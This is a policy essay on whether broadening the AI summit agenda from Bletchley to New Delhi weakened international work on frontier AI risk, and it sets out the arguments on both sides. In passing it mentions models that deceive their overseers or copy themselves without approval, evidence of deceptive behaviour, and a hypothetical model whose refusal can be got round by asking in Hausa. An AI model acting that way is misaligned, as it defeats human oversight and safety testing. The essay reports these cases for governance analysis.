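# Does Widening the International AI Agenda Weaken Attention to Frontier Risk?

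## What is being argued about: frontier risk, deployment and the AI summits

The AI summits are international meetings at which governments, technology companies and researchers discuss artificial intelligence and how to govern it. Britain held the first in November 2023 at Bletchley Park and focused it largely on the dangers of the most capable AI models. South Korea, France and India hosted the next three. Each host added subjects, and by February 2026 the agenda included public services, jobs, energy use, scientific research, access to computing power and economic growth.

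Observers disagree about how this widening affected the original subject, and both sides have evidence. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh recalled in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI, that researchers at the February 2025 summit gave their talks on emerging security threats in hotels around the city. But a year later in New Delhi, 89 countries endorsed a declaration, compared with 28 at Bletchley. A diplomat may well count that as progress, but the declaration contained no tests for dangerous models, so someone who wanted governments to agree on such tests may not care how many signed it.

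### Frontier AI, frontier risk and deployment concerns

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build them, mostly in the United States and China. The model behind ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in late 2022, was frontier AI until newer models surpassed it.

This shifting definition drew criticism early. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, called "frontier model" an "undefinable moving-target term" that leaves existing models outside regulation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*. He was criticising a definition that four AI companies had proposed in July 2023, which covered only models that exceed the most advanced existing ones and so, read literally, none then on sale. Governments at Bletchley chose "match or exceed", as did the companies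 that made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises from the Seoul summit of May 2024 (the Seoul commitments), whose text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). That wording includes the best current models, which answers most of Strait's objection, but it still leaves out older models, however many people use them.

Frontier risk is severe harm that such models could cause or enable. Before Bletchley, the UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) divided it into misuse, where someone uses a model to do damage, and loss of control, where a system acts against its makers' intentions. As an example of misuse, ministers at Seoul described a model that gives meaningful help to a non-state group trying to make a chemical or biological weapon. For loss of control, they pointed to models that deceive their overseers or copy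 themselves without human approval. Catastrophic risk is the part of frontier risk that could kill very many people or do lasting damage to whole societies, as an engineered epidemic would. A cyberattack that shut a country's banks for a week would be severe but not catastrophic.

Deployment concerns are questions about AI in use: whether it works in clinics, schools, farms and welfare offices, who has access to it and who gets hurt. Kamala Harris, then US vice president, gave the best-known example on the opening day of the 2023 Bletchley summit. If a faulty algorithm throws an elderly person off a healthcare plan, Harris asked, is that not existential for him? Michael Frank quoted the remark in *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, written for the Washington think tank CSIS, and judged the underlying complaint to be perhaps the sharpest point of contention at the summit. Many civil society groups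 feared that a focus on frontier models would undermine work on bias, discrimination and automated decisions. By 2025 other critics were making the opposite complaint, that everything else was crowding out frontier risk. Both complaints assume that attention to one subject reduces attention to the other.

The algorithm in Harris's example need not be frontier AI, since an old and simple scoring program could do the same harm. The remedy would probably lie with a health insurance regulator, whereas the remedy for a model that helps with weapons lies largely with the company that trains it. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, trace this division through British policy. Until 2022 the government wanted existing regulators to govern AI at the point of use, and it did not want to regulate the technology itself. ChatGPT strengthened doubts about whether that was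 enough, and Britain set up an AI Safety Institute to monitor risks from the models.

The two subjects overlap. If a hospital runs a frontier model, a fault in the model may be both a frontier risk and a deployment problem. Delegates at the Bletchley summit discussed frontier risks (misuse, unexpected capabilities and loss of control) and the effects of AI's spread through society, including bias, job losses and the concentration of wealth.

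### The summit series

Official texts give most of the dates and signatories. The UK government's text of *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists the countries. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) includes both the leaders' and the ministers' texts, and the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published the Paris statement with its signatories. Geneva's dates and priorities come from NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026).

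| Date | Host | Official name | Main subjects | Signatories of the declaration | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | AI Safety Summit | Misuse and loss of control of frontier AI | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in October 2024 | Bletchley Declaration; plan for an international scientific report |
| 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea, with the UK as co-chair | AI Seoul Summit | Safety, innovation, inclusivity | Leaders: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers: 27 countries and the EU | Seoul commitments, at first from 16 companies |
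| 10–11 February 2025 | France, with India as co-chair | AI Action Summit | Public service AI, work, innovation and culture, trust, global governance | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | Joint statement; platform for public interest AI |
| 16–21 February 2026 | India | AI Impact Summit | Seven themes, from skills and science to energy efficiency and trusted AI | 89 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | New Delhi Declaration; several voluntary platforms |
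| 21–22 June 2027 | Switzerland | Geneva AI Summit 2027 | AI for prosperity; trustworthy, responsible and safe use | Not yet held | Not yet held |

Bletchley's scope was deliberately narrow. According to Frank, British officials argued that other forums either dealt mainly with different aspects of AI or included only advanced economies. Nine of the countries at Bletchley, including China, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria, did not belong to any of the three main forums. The summit's practical results matched its scope. In a statement to the UK Parliament, the government listed a report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and the new AI Safety Institute.

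Ritchie and colleagues trace the idea of a British AI summit to a 2018 report from a House of Lords committee, which wanted London to host a global summit on the ethical deployment of AI by the end of 2019. The committee considered superintelligent machines and concluded that the real risks were "far more mundane". Anyone who starts the story with the 2023 Bletchley summit sees a focused process that later broadened, but Bletchley looks more like an exception if the story starts in 2018. The Bletchley Declaration was broader than the summit's reputation, since its signatories also mentioned public services, food security and help for developing countries, but its agenda for further work was about frontier risk.

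Widening means adding subjects to a meeting that earlier dealt mainly with frontier risk. It began in Seoul, where leaders put innovation and inclusivity beside safety as related goals. Yet the Seoul summit also produced the companies' safety commitments and the ministers' most specific language on weapons and loss of oversight, which counts against the view that a broader agenda must weaken work on frontier risk.

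The Paris summit was a bigger change. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* described a move from an exclusive focus on safety to a focus on "action", which in practice meant adopting AI. "Exclusive" is too strong, since Seoul had already added other topics. The French foreign ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) set out five themes, and safety fit most naturally under trust in AI. France also used the summit to launch a coalition of 91 partners for environmentally sustainable AI, which the French ecology ministry announced in *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025).

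New Delhi was the first summit in the Global South, as Nolan noted in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The term covers the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and the Pacific. Reports differ on how many signed the declaration because governments kept joining. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) gave 86 countries and two international organisations. The list in the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) has 87 countries, plus the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development. By 24 February, three more countries had joined the original 86, bringing the total to 91 countries and organisations, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The declaration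 is dated 18–19 February, while Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) gives 16 to 21 February for the whole event.

The lengthening list of signatories is not a very good measure of how well a broad agenda works. China signed at Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi but appears on neither Seoul list. Six Bletchley signatories are missing from Canada's copy of the Paris list: Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States. All but Türkiye endorsed the New Delhi text a year later. New Delhi's agenda was at least as broad as that of Paris, so breadth alone cannot explain who stayed out in 2025. Britain objected that the Paris statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on national security, which is close to a complaint about dilution. Observers attributed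 the American refusal partly to language on diversity and inclusion.

Switzerland will host the next summit, in Geneva in 2027, and the United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026).

### Other forums

A subject that loses time at the summits may get it in other venues. The United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to all governments, covers the social, economic and ethical effects of AI, safe and trustworthy AI, and capacity-building, which means helping countries gain the skills, computing power, data and institutions to use and assess AI. It first met in July 2026, as Swissinfo reported in *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026). The G7, seven large advanced economies, runs the Hiroshima Process, which includes a code of conduct for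 organisations that develop advanced AI systems. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, adopted principles in 2019 under which AI in general should be inclusive, fair, transparent, safe and accountable.

Of these, the G7 code comes closest to Bletchley's subject, but China is outside the G7. The UN includes nearly every country, but its agenda is at least as wide as New Delhi's. Before 2023, no forum that included both the United States and China focused narrowly on frontier models, which is largely why some people are so concerned about how the summits have changed.

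### Three meanings of dilution

Dilution is a loss of attention to frontier risk caused by widening the agenda, not just one that coincides with it. Ó hÉigeartaigh regards the Paris summit as a serious setback, but also describes it as adapting to new political realities after the 2024 American election. If governments had already lost interest in regulation, the broad agenda may have been a symptom of that, and a narrower summit in the same month might have achieved just as little.

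People also use the word for three different losses. Frontier risk can take up a smaller share of a meeting. It can get less total attention, measured in hours, staff or money. Or the work on it can produce weaker results, such as vaguer promises or fewer tests of new models.

Frontier risk can take up a smaller share of the agenda even as it gets more hours. Suppose that one meeting has 12 hours of sessions, all on frontier risk, and a later meeting has 200 hours, a seventh of them on frontier risk. The share falls from 100% to about 14%, but the hours more than double, from 12 to about 29. The later meeting would give frontier risk fewer hours than the first only if the share fell below 6%, since 12 is 6% of 200.

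It also matters who spends the hours. A large summit runs many sessions at once, and a minister can sit in only one of them at a time. Suppose a minister has 12 hours at either meeting and divides them among topics in the same proportions as the programme. All 12 go to frontier risk at the small meeting, and about 1.7 at the large one. More hours go to the subject at the large meeting in total, even though the person with the authority to commit a government spends far less time on it. Something like this seems to have happened in Paris, where the talks in hotels would add to a count of hours without having reached many heads of state.

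These figures do not determine the results. Twelve hours in one room might produce a common testing standard or a quarrel. The 29 hours might be scattered across panels that nobody follows up, or they might draw in a government that later funds its own testing centre. Of the three losses, a fall in share is the easiest to demonstrate, since a programme or declaration can show it, but it is the weakest evidence that anyone is less safe.

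There are three main views of what widening has done. Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that mixing frontier risk with other subjects dilutes the work on all of them, and that safety and security need dedicated processes. The opposite view, from an article on eTrade for all, a UN-led platform on digital trade and development, is that Paris succeeded because it rebalanced a debate fixed on one kind of risk towards inclusion, development and the public good. A third group holds that trade promotion displaced both frontier risk and these broader aims, and can point to the €109 billion of private investment that President Emmanuel Macron announced for France around the Paris summit. Discussion of AI's present harms was also muted at the summit.

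## The case that a wider agenda weakens attention to frontier risk

Several of the people who argue that widening has hurt work on frontier risk were involved in the early summits. The fullest version of their argument is *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a policy memo led from the University of Oxford and published in January 2025, a month before the Paris summit. One of its four main authors, Henry de Zoete, had run the British government's work on the Bletchley summit. The other 29 authors included researchers in Beijing and Shanghai and staff of Google DeepMind. The memo calls for the series to keep its core focus on the most capable AI systems, with room for other topics that the host cares about.

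That same month Dennis, Clifford and colleagues published *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit* for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research non-profit. They warned that a broader scope risked "diluting the original focus on AI safety", but said it might also bring in rising AI powers such as India and make room to discuss how countries share the benefits of AI.

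A year later Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of AI Safety Connect, raised the same worry about the New Delhi summit and its seven themes. He told the news site Transformer, for its article *India’s AI summit is trying to do too much*, that he was "a bit worried" about "a dilution of what was started at Bletchley". He thought a good consultant would have told the hosts to push one thing, or maybe two.

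Four of the five GovAI authors and Miailhe also worked on the Oxford memo, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the number of names suggests. Others reached similar conclusions separately, including in two RUSI commentaries on the Paris summit. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) called New Delhi "too crowded a platform, with too many agendas".

### The claim that frontier risk had only one forum

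On this view, widening the agenda could hurt work on frontier risk more than it could help other subjects. Velasco and colleagues wrote that "no other forum is dedicated specifically to the most capable AI systems", while bodies such as the UN, the G20 and the OECD already dealt with AI more generally. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Britain had similarly defended Bletchley's narrow scope, leaving other harms to existing international and domestic processes.

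Suppose ministers spend 12 hours a year on frontier risk, all of them at the summit, and 100 hours on AI and development in other forums. If the summit's host moves six hours from frontier risk to development, frontier risk loses half its time and development gains 6%. Someone who cares equally about both could still oppose the move.

Development had other forums. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, has held its AI for Good summit since 2017, with projects in healthcare, disaster response, education and food security, according to NDTV. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that around 100 states sent representatives to a Group of Friends on AI capacity-building. But a forum can exist without achieving much. One of the processes Britain pointed to in 2023 was its own white paper on AI regulation, which, as the law professor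 Lilian Edwards noted at the time, "makes no regulatory changes".

The other half of the claim, that frontier risk had nowhere else to go, is true only if it means that no other suitable forum included China. The G7's code of conduct for developers of advanced AI contains 11 commitments, though companies have not signed it as they have some national pledges, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). A network of government AI safety institutes from nine countries and the EU was also working together on research and testing. China belonged to neither group. It belongs to the UN, but Dennis and colleagues thought the UN was badly suited to detailed technical agreements between major powers.

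Only the summits combined a focus on frontier AI with the presence of the United States, China and the leading companies. That combination was already weakening before France widened the agenda, since China did not sign the Seoul Declaration.

The gap has also changed since January 2025. In a follow-up to the Oxford memo, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) noted that the UN had set up its Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Dialogue's agenda is too wide for it to replace Bletchley, but the summits are no longer the only place to raise frontier risk with both Washington and Beijing.

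### How widening could do the damage

The first argument is that a wider agenda leaves less time for frontier risk. Bletchley brought together a little over 150 people, according to the Atlantic Council, and they mostly discussed frontier AI. Fathom's *The Biggest AI Summit Yet* describes 400 official sessions over five days in New Delhi, many of them held at the same time.

Officials can also do only so much preparation. Velasco and colleagues explain that a summit's prestige gives the negotiators who prepare it some leverage over governments and companies. A host can use that leverage for only so many requests. The main request to companies in Seoul was to publish safety frameworks. Before New Delhi, Abhishek Singh, one of the lead organisers, told Transformer that India hoped to persuade frontier companies to share data on how people use their models, so that governments could plan training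 for workers. The aim was sensible, but on the dilution view it used up an opportunity to ask for something about frontier risk.

If this step is right, ministers and senior officials should spend fewer hours on frontier risk after the agenda widens, leaving specialists to discuss it among themselves. The evidence from New Delhi is mixed. Sharma's *AI Security and Guardrails Take Focus at AI Safety Connect* describes a meeting that Miailhe's own organisation held during the summit on verification, evaluation standards and accountability for frontier AI. About 250 people came, according to *Global Leaders Unite in Delhi to Forge AI Safety Cooperation Framework*. That is more than attended the whole Bletchley summit. But Investor.bg's *Как глобалните усилия за безопасност на изкуствения интелект се обърнаха*, a Bulgarian retelling of a Politico report, reports 35,000 delegates in New Delhi,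 and 250 is less than 1% of that. So the share of attention fell steeply, though the number of people discussing frontier risk may well have grown. Neither figure shows how much time ministers gave it, which matters most for this step.

A summit can also get less of leaders' time for reasons unrelated to its agenda. Switzerland has budgeted about 6 million francs for the Geneva summit and, to limit costs, will not hold a meeting of heads of state and government, according to Blick's *Genève recevra le plus grand sommet mondial sur l'IA en 2027*.

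Hosts also have their own reasons to add subjects. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) predicted that states would use the summits to highlight their particular priorities. Those priorities often include promoting domestic industry. According to Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*, participants in Paris sat through endless promotion of French start-ups, above all Mistral, an AI company co-founded by a former French digital minister. Singh openly described one aim of the New Delhi summit as "projecting India as the service provider for AI for the whole world". TIME reported that many AI companies announced deals with Indian firms that week.

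If hosts' interests drive the agenda, each summit should resemble its host's industrial policy. This has been roughly true so far, including at Bletchley. Britain had unusual expertise in AI safety, and Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet suggest in RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* that it could use this expertise as a competitive advantage. A safety summit suited Britain in roughly the way an investment summit suited France. The agenda may have been narrow because Britain hosted first, in which case it was always unlikely to survive a change of host.

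The third step in the argument is that, as more governments joined the talks, those that build frontier models would share less and those that do not would steer the discussion towards access. Lucia Velasco, the memo's lead author, asked Transformer why an AI superpower would discuss any national security aspect of AI with a country at the opposite end of AI development. Velasco argued that it would make no sense to talk to every country about a new model in a particular facility that had shown signs of rogue behaviour.

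One would then expect the smallest groups to reach the most specific agreements. Bletchley fits this quite well. Every invited government signed the declaration on the first day, and a smaller group of leaders agreed a further statement on safety testing on the second. Seoul used the same two-part format.

But the number of people in the room seems to explain the weaker attention to frontier risk better than a fall in the proportion of countries that can build frontier models. By Transformer's own account, only the United States and China can build them, so 26 of the 28 countries at Bletchley could not.

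Widening a summit may also weaken its joint statement. Velasco and colleagues list "watered-down outcomes" among the risks of opening a summit to all countries, because drafters must satisfy more governments. Ó hÉigeartaigh's objection to mixing subjects, in the first RUSI commentary, implies that adding subjects would have the same effect even if the governments stayed the same. The critics' main example is the Paris statement. Herbie Bradley, who had worked at the UK AI Safety Institute, said in Transformer's *Leaked* that a draft of it "says effectively nothing except for platitudes".

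If involving more governments makes a text vaguer, the text should lose detail as more of them work on it. The Paris statement is a poor example of this. The leaked draft, dated 30 January, 11 days before the summit opened, was already vague, and Transformer later found the final statement identical to it. Earlier consultations may have removed sharper wording, but there is no public evidence that dozens of signatories removed it.

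American pressure only partly explains why the summit statement omitted existential risk. Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a Times report that the United States had insisted that the statement not mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. The statement mentions the environment and the UN anyway, and France needed little persuading to leave out existential risk, since the summit's chief organiser, Anne Bouverot, had already dismissed such risks as "science fiction".

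Finally, a new host with a full programme may forget what earlier summits promised. In Seoul, governments agreed to identify the thresholds at which a frontier model would pose severe risks without safeguards, and aimed to have proposals ready before Paris. The Paris statement contained no thresholds and no plan for producing them. According to Campos and Touzet's RUSI commentary, the programme also left out any follow-up with the companies that had promised safety frameworks in time for Paris.

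If follow-up matters, promises should lapse once the next host stops asking about them. The governments' promise on thresholds seems to have lapsed this way, but the companies' promise does not. *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, published in February 2025 by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, reviewed new frameworks from Amazon, Microsoft and xAI and noted that all the major Western developers now had one. Some were weak, and xAI had marked every page of its framework as a draft. Still, the summit date seems to have worked as a deadline, even though the deadline had no place in the programme. After New Delhi, the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, said it would track what all four summits had promised, which the hosts might have been expected to do themselves.

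### Which steps depend on scarce attention

Two imaginary summits help show at which of these steps widening the agenda itself causes the harm. In one, the host and members stay the same and only the number of subjects grows. In the other, the agenda stays on frontier risk while the host changes or more countries join.

| Step | More subjects, same host and members | Same subjects, new host or more members |
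|---|---|---|
| Leaders and officials run short of time | Yes | Only if more speakers share the same hours |
| The host favours its own industry | No | Yes |
| Governments hold back sensitive information | No | Yes |
| The joint text grows vague | Possibly, if negotiators have less time for each subject | Yes, if new signatories can block wording |
| Earlier promises lapse | Possibly, if officials are overloaded | Yes, if the new host ignores them |

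Of these problems, only the shortage of time clearly depends on attention being scarce. A host's favouritism or a reluctance to share secrets could ruin a summit that discussed only frontier risk, so much of what critics say about Paris, such as the promotion of Mistral, is evidence about the host rather than the number of subjects. Whether time spent on one AI issue reduces the time spent on another is a separate empirical question, and the case against a wider agenda depends on it more than supporters of that case tend to admit.

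Those who blame the wider agenda could answer that its effects are hard to separate in practice from those of a larger membership, because a host that adds agriculture and jobs will invite countries and companies that care about them. This is probably right for New Delhi. Widening would then be responsible for some of the vagueness and secrecy, unless a host could have run a broad programme alongside a small closed meeting on frontier risk, as the Oxford memo proposed.

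The G7 is a useful comparison because its membership has not grown. According to Lawfare, its leaders' 2025 statement on AI and prosperity considerably narrowed their earlier emphasis on AI's global risks and left out biological threats. It focused on speeding up adoption, meeting energy demand and supporting new markets. If attention to global risks fell at the G7 and the much larger summits at about the same time, a common political cause looks more likely than crowded programmes. Mowshowitz explains the Paris summit in a similar way, blaming French fundraising and the new American administration far more than the breadth of the agenda.

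France later came closer to testing the effect of the agenda itself. On 9 November 2026 President Macron held a meeting of about 50 participants that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a declaration by states and companies on frontier models. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), the signatories promised to create a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models, covering weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Developers also promised mechanisms for shutting their systems down. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, attended. France had the same president and the same favoured AI company as in February 2025, so the host's interests cannot explain the difference between the two meetings. The smaller and narrower format may have helped, as the dilution argument predicts. But governments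 had become more worried about AI in the intervening 21 months, which could account for both the format and the result.

The New Delhi summit did not go quite as badly as critics had expected. Leading frontier companies endorsed a set of voluntary agreements with two core commitments (Fortune, 2026), although Transformer had written that nobody expected concrete commitments like those made at Bletchley and Seoul. It is unclear whether the New Delhi commitments were worth as much as Seoul's, but a broad summit could evidently still get signatures from the most important companies.

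### The problem of who would attend a narrow forum

A narrow forum may still achieve little if key countries stay away, as some people who worry about dilution accept. Dennis and colleagues wrote that without the United States and China the series risked becoming "a largely empty exercise". Chatham House, which favours smaller meetings, regards many governance efforts as non-starters without both countries.

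Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks a narrow focus makes American participation easier to win, because rules for a few advanced models are less of a burden than regulation across the whole economy. This was hard to argue in February 2025, when Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that he was not there to talk about AI safety. A summit devoted entirely to safety is unlikely to have pleased him more. The argument looked stronger by November 2026, because the US treasury secretary came to the Paris Call meeting. However, ABC Color's list of the governments attending does not include China.

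The absence of most other countries matters less for some purposes than for others. An agreement on how companies test models before release needs the few governments with jurisdiction over those companies. Early warning of a cyberattack or an engineered epidemic needs cooperation wherever it begins. The Oxford memo suggested 16 members for its frontier track, none of them African or Latin American, though Brazil, Chile, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda had all been at Bletchley.

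Those countries would also need a reason to attend. Many governments in the Global South put access to computing, data and AI infrastructure first, according to Chatham House. A meeting about the dangers of models they do not build offers them none of these. Campos and Touzet called the Paris summit a setback for managing AI risk, but they took inspiration from the 1955 Geneva conference on nuclear technology. Governments went there to share knowledge about civilian uses, and Campos and Touzet say this helped create a forum for discussing nuclear risks during the Cold War.

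## The case that a wider agenda improves international AI governance

Most defenders of the wider agenda think subjects such as farming and jobs belong in AI governance on their own merits, not as a way to attract more governments to summits, though adding them may have that effect. Some defenders made this argument before the first summit opened.

### Objections to Bletchley's scope

On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 organisations and experts published an open letter to British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak. Two British campaign groups, Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group, coordinated it with the TUC, the federation of British trade unions. The signatories called the summit a missed opportunity and said it had marginalised the communities and workers most affected by AI, according to Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a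 “missed opportunity”* (2023). The TUC noted that the signatories included the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation.

In an excerpt published by UNI Global Union, an international federation of service workers' unions, the signatories made the central complaint that a closed-door event was "overly focused on speculation about the remote 'existential risks'" of frontier systems. They pointed out that the companies building those systems were also trying to shape the rules. Kate Bell of the TUC added, in Open Rights Group's *Letter to Rishi Sunak*, that AI already affected who gets hired and fired, while working people had no part in the discussions.

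Some of this criticism concerns the summit's subject, and some concerns who was invited. Britain could have invited unions to discuss biological weapons, which would have widened the guest list without changing the subject. A private meeting between ministers and software companies about hiring algorithms would have covered the subject the critics wanted but still excluded them. The complaint about corporate influence is also about who was invited. If companies were writing the rules for frontier models to suit themselves, unions and human rights groups had a good reason to join that discussion, but not an obvious reason to change its subject.

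### What two quiet years can show

By February 2026 the organisers of the New Delhi summit were making a similar case. The week before it, Abhishek Singh, the head of India's national AI programme, told Transformer that "the conversations have moved on from Bletchley Park". He wanted the summit to promote uses of AI that empower people and to widen access to computing power, datasets and algorithms, especially for the Global South. Safety stayed on the agenda, in a working group led by Brazil and Japan. Singh accepted that risks remained, citing Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, as a sign of them, but added that "over the last two years, the worst has not come true".

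Two years without a catastrophe are weak evidence that the annual risk is low. Suppose that the chance of a catastrophe is the same every year, *p*. The chance of two quiet years in a row is then (1 − *p*)², which is 98% if *p* is 1% and 81% if *p* is 10%. Someone who began by thinking these two estimates equally likely should now give the higher one a probability of about 45%. Ruling out an annual risk of 10% with 95% confidence would take about 29 quiet years.

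Singh's observation does count against the view that disaster would come almost immediately. If *p* were 50%, the chance of two years without a disaster would be only 25%.

The calculation also favours Singh because it assumes constant risk, although the models were changing quickly. Transformer pointed out that Anthropic and OpenAI had warned a week earlier that they could no longer rule out serious risks from their latest models. In July 2026 Yoshua Bengio said in UN News' *Africa: Global Push for AI Governance* that science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, and cited growing evidence of deceptive behaviour. Failing to rule out a harm is very different from expecting it, but these warnings were about the models of 2026. Singh's two quiet years mostly involved weaker models, so they reveal little about the risk from newer ones.

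The better arguments for a wider agenda are compatible with worrying a good deal about frontier risk. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, attended all four summits and discussed them with Nidhi Singh of Carnegie India in *From Bletchley Park to Delhi and What Comes Next* (2026). According to the notes published with the interview, he thinks the conversations in New Delhi did not dilute the safety agenda and were a necessary part of building one that the rest of the world could join. He also thinks people still do not take loss of control seriously enough.

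### Countries that use AI but do not build it

Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian ambassador who co-chaired the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, told UN News that developing countries in particular fear falling so far behind in AI that they may never catch up.

Most governments only have power over how AI is used. A health minister can choose which diagnostic system to buy, what evidence to ask the seller for and who is responsible when the system fails. An agenda about how companies train and test frontier models gives that minister almost nothing to decide. In New Delhi, Cuéllar heard people discuss crop yields, public services and what AI would mean for jobs and families, all subjects on which most governments can act.

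This is a good reason to discuss how AI is used, but a weaker reason to do so at a summit. A Kenyan minister can regulate a Kenyan hospital's use of AI without an international meeting, but cannot make a company in California test a model. An epidemic engineered with AI would not stop at the borders of the countries that build AI, so countries that only use it arguably need an international forum for frontier risk more than for anything else.

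Buyers have some power over sellers if they act together. In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), Urvashi Aneja and Aarushi Gupta of Digital Futures Lab, an Indian research group, suggest that the UN should help governments and civil society with procurement standards, disclosure requirements for models, and incident-reporting systems. A hundred governments that refused to buy a model without seeing its safety tests might well influence its developer. This would also help with frontier risk, but the buyers would have to agree on what to ask for, and a wide agenda does not by itself produce that agreement.

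### Harm that has already happened

African researchers have made the most detailed argument that AI safety begins with systems already in use. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) describes several cases. During Kenya's 2022 elections, AI-altered audio clips and social media bots spread false stories and worsened ethnic tensions. Deepfakes and AI-generated hate speech did similar damage in Ethiopia during the Tigray war. Ugandan police said facial recognition cameras had helped them track down and arrest more than 836 suspects, and activists feared how a government with a poor human rights record would use the technology. OpenAI banned the accounts of a Ghanaian group that had used ChatGPT to write comments and articles intended to influence a presidential election.

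Only the Ghanaian case clearly involves a model from a frontier company, and it shows that someone tried to influence the vote, not that they succeeded. Kenya held its election in August 2022, before ChatGPT was released. A forum limited to frontier models would have missed most of these harms, as supporters of a wider agenda argue.

Segun and colleagues still include existential risks in their definition of AI safety, and they do not ask anyone to drop frontier risk. They take their categories (malicious use, malfunction and systemic risks) from the 2025 edition of the scientific report that governments commissioned at Bletchley. They object to who has taken part so far and to how little attention goes to social and economic effects. Rachel Adams, one of the lead authors and the founder of the Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa, told Transformer that mainstream safety discussions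 had not adequately included expertise from the Global South. Niki Iliadis of The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, agreed and called this a flaw in the field.

Harms from AI systems already in use are easier to work on because people can count them. A ministry can record how often a welfare algorithm wrongly stops a payment, try a remedy and count again. Nobody can do this with an event that has not happened. But harms that are easier to measure are not necessarily larger, and a government that worked only on harms it could count would never prepare for a first catastrophe.

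Work on present harms could also find dangers that a developer's own tests miss. Segun and colleagues propose an early warning system with test suites for more than 25 African languages. Suppose a model refuses to explain how to culture a dangerous virus when asked in English, but answers the same question in Hausa. Testers who work only in English would call it safe. A wider agenda would bring in people able to find this fault, which matters both to countries that want AI to work in their own languages and to people worried about biological weapons.

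### Who gets to make the rules

The UN's case for a broader forum is about legitimacy. Countries with advanced AI industries have largely designed the rules so far, while "the countries most exposed to AI's consequences have had the least say", according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). CADE's *Civil society submission urges UN AI dialogue to prioritise Global Majority governance concerns* summarises a related complaint that the Tech Global Institute submitted to the UN. The institute wants policies from Africa, Asia and Latin America to be treated as more than secondary versions of European or American ones.

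People who worry about catastrophic risk can accept this argument too. Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, said that concentrated commercial and geopolitical interests largely dictate the speed and direction of AI, and called for a "coordinated international and democratic approach", according to ITU.

The argument has a moral version, that people should have a say in rules that affect them, and a practical version, that governments are less likely to enforce rules they had no part in writing. Both are stronger for some rules than others. Suppose that the United States and China agreed to make their companies test every new model for help with biological weapons. Kenya would have had no vote, but it is hard to see what it would have lost. If the two countries agreed instead that only approved governments could buy the strongest models, Kenya would have a serious grievance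 and perhaps a reason to undermine the agreement. A small group of states can restrain its own companies without losing much legitimacy, but it has much less right to decide what everyone else may use.

Strictly speaking, legitimacy is a reason to include more countries, not more subjects, since all UN members could meet to discuss only frontier risk. In practice, though, governments that take part as equals will want an equal say in the agenda, and many would choose subjects other than frontier risk.

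Universal membership has its own problems. The United Nations counted delegations from 163 countries at the Global Dialogue, but Aneja and Gupta note that the United States was absent, staying outside the process or at its edge. This makes the Dialogue a much less promising place to raise frontier risk with Washington than its mandate suggests. Aneja and Gupta add that the UN has no power to turn the talks into enforceable commitments, and that including a government does not ensure that its people are represented. A government that uses AI to watch its opponents, for example, may represent those opponents' interests poorly.

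### Capacity to assess and contain risks

The case for a wider agenda bears most directly on frontier risk when it concerns countries' capacity to govern AI. In its submission to the UN, the OECD (2026) said that gaps in AI governance in many developing economies are closely linked to shortages of connectivity, data, skills, computing power, policy tools and money.

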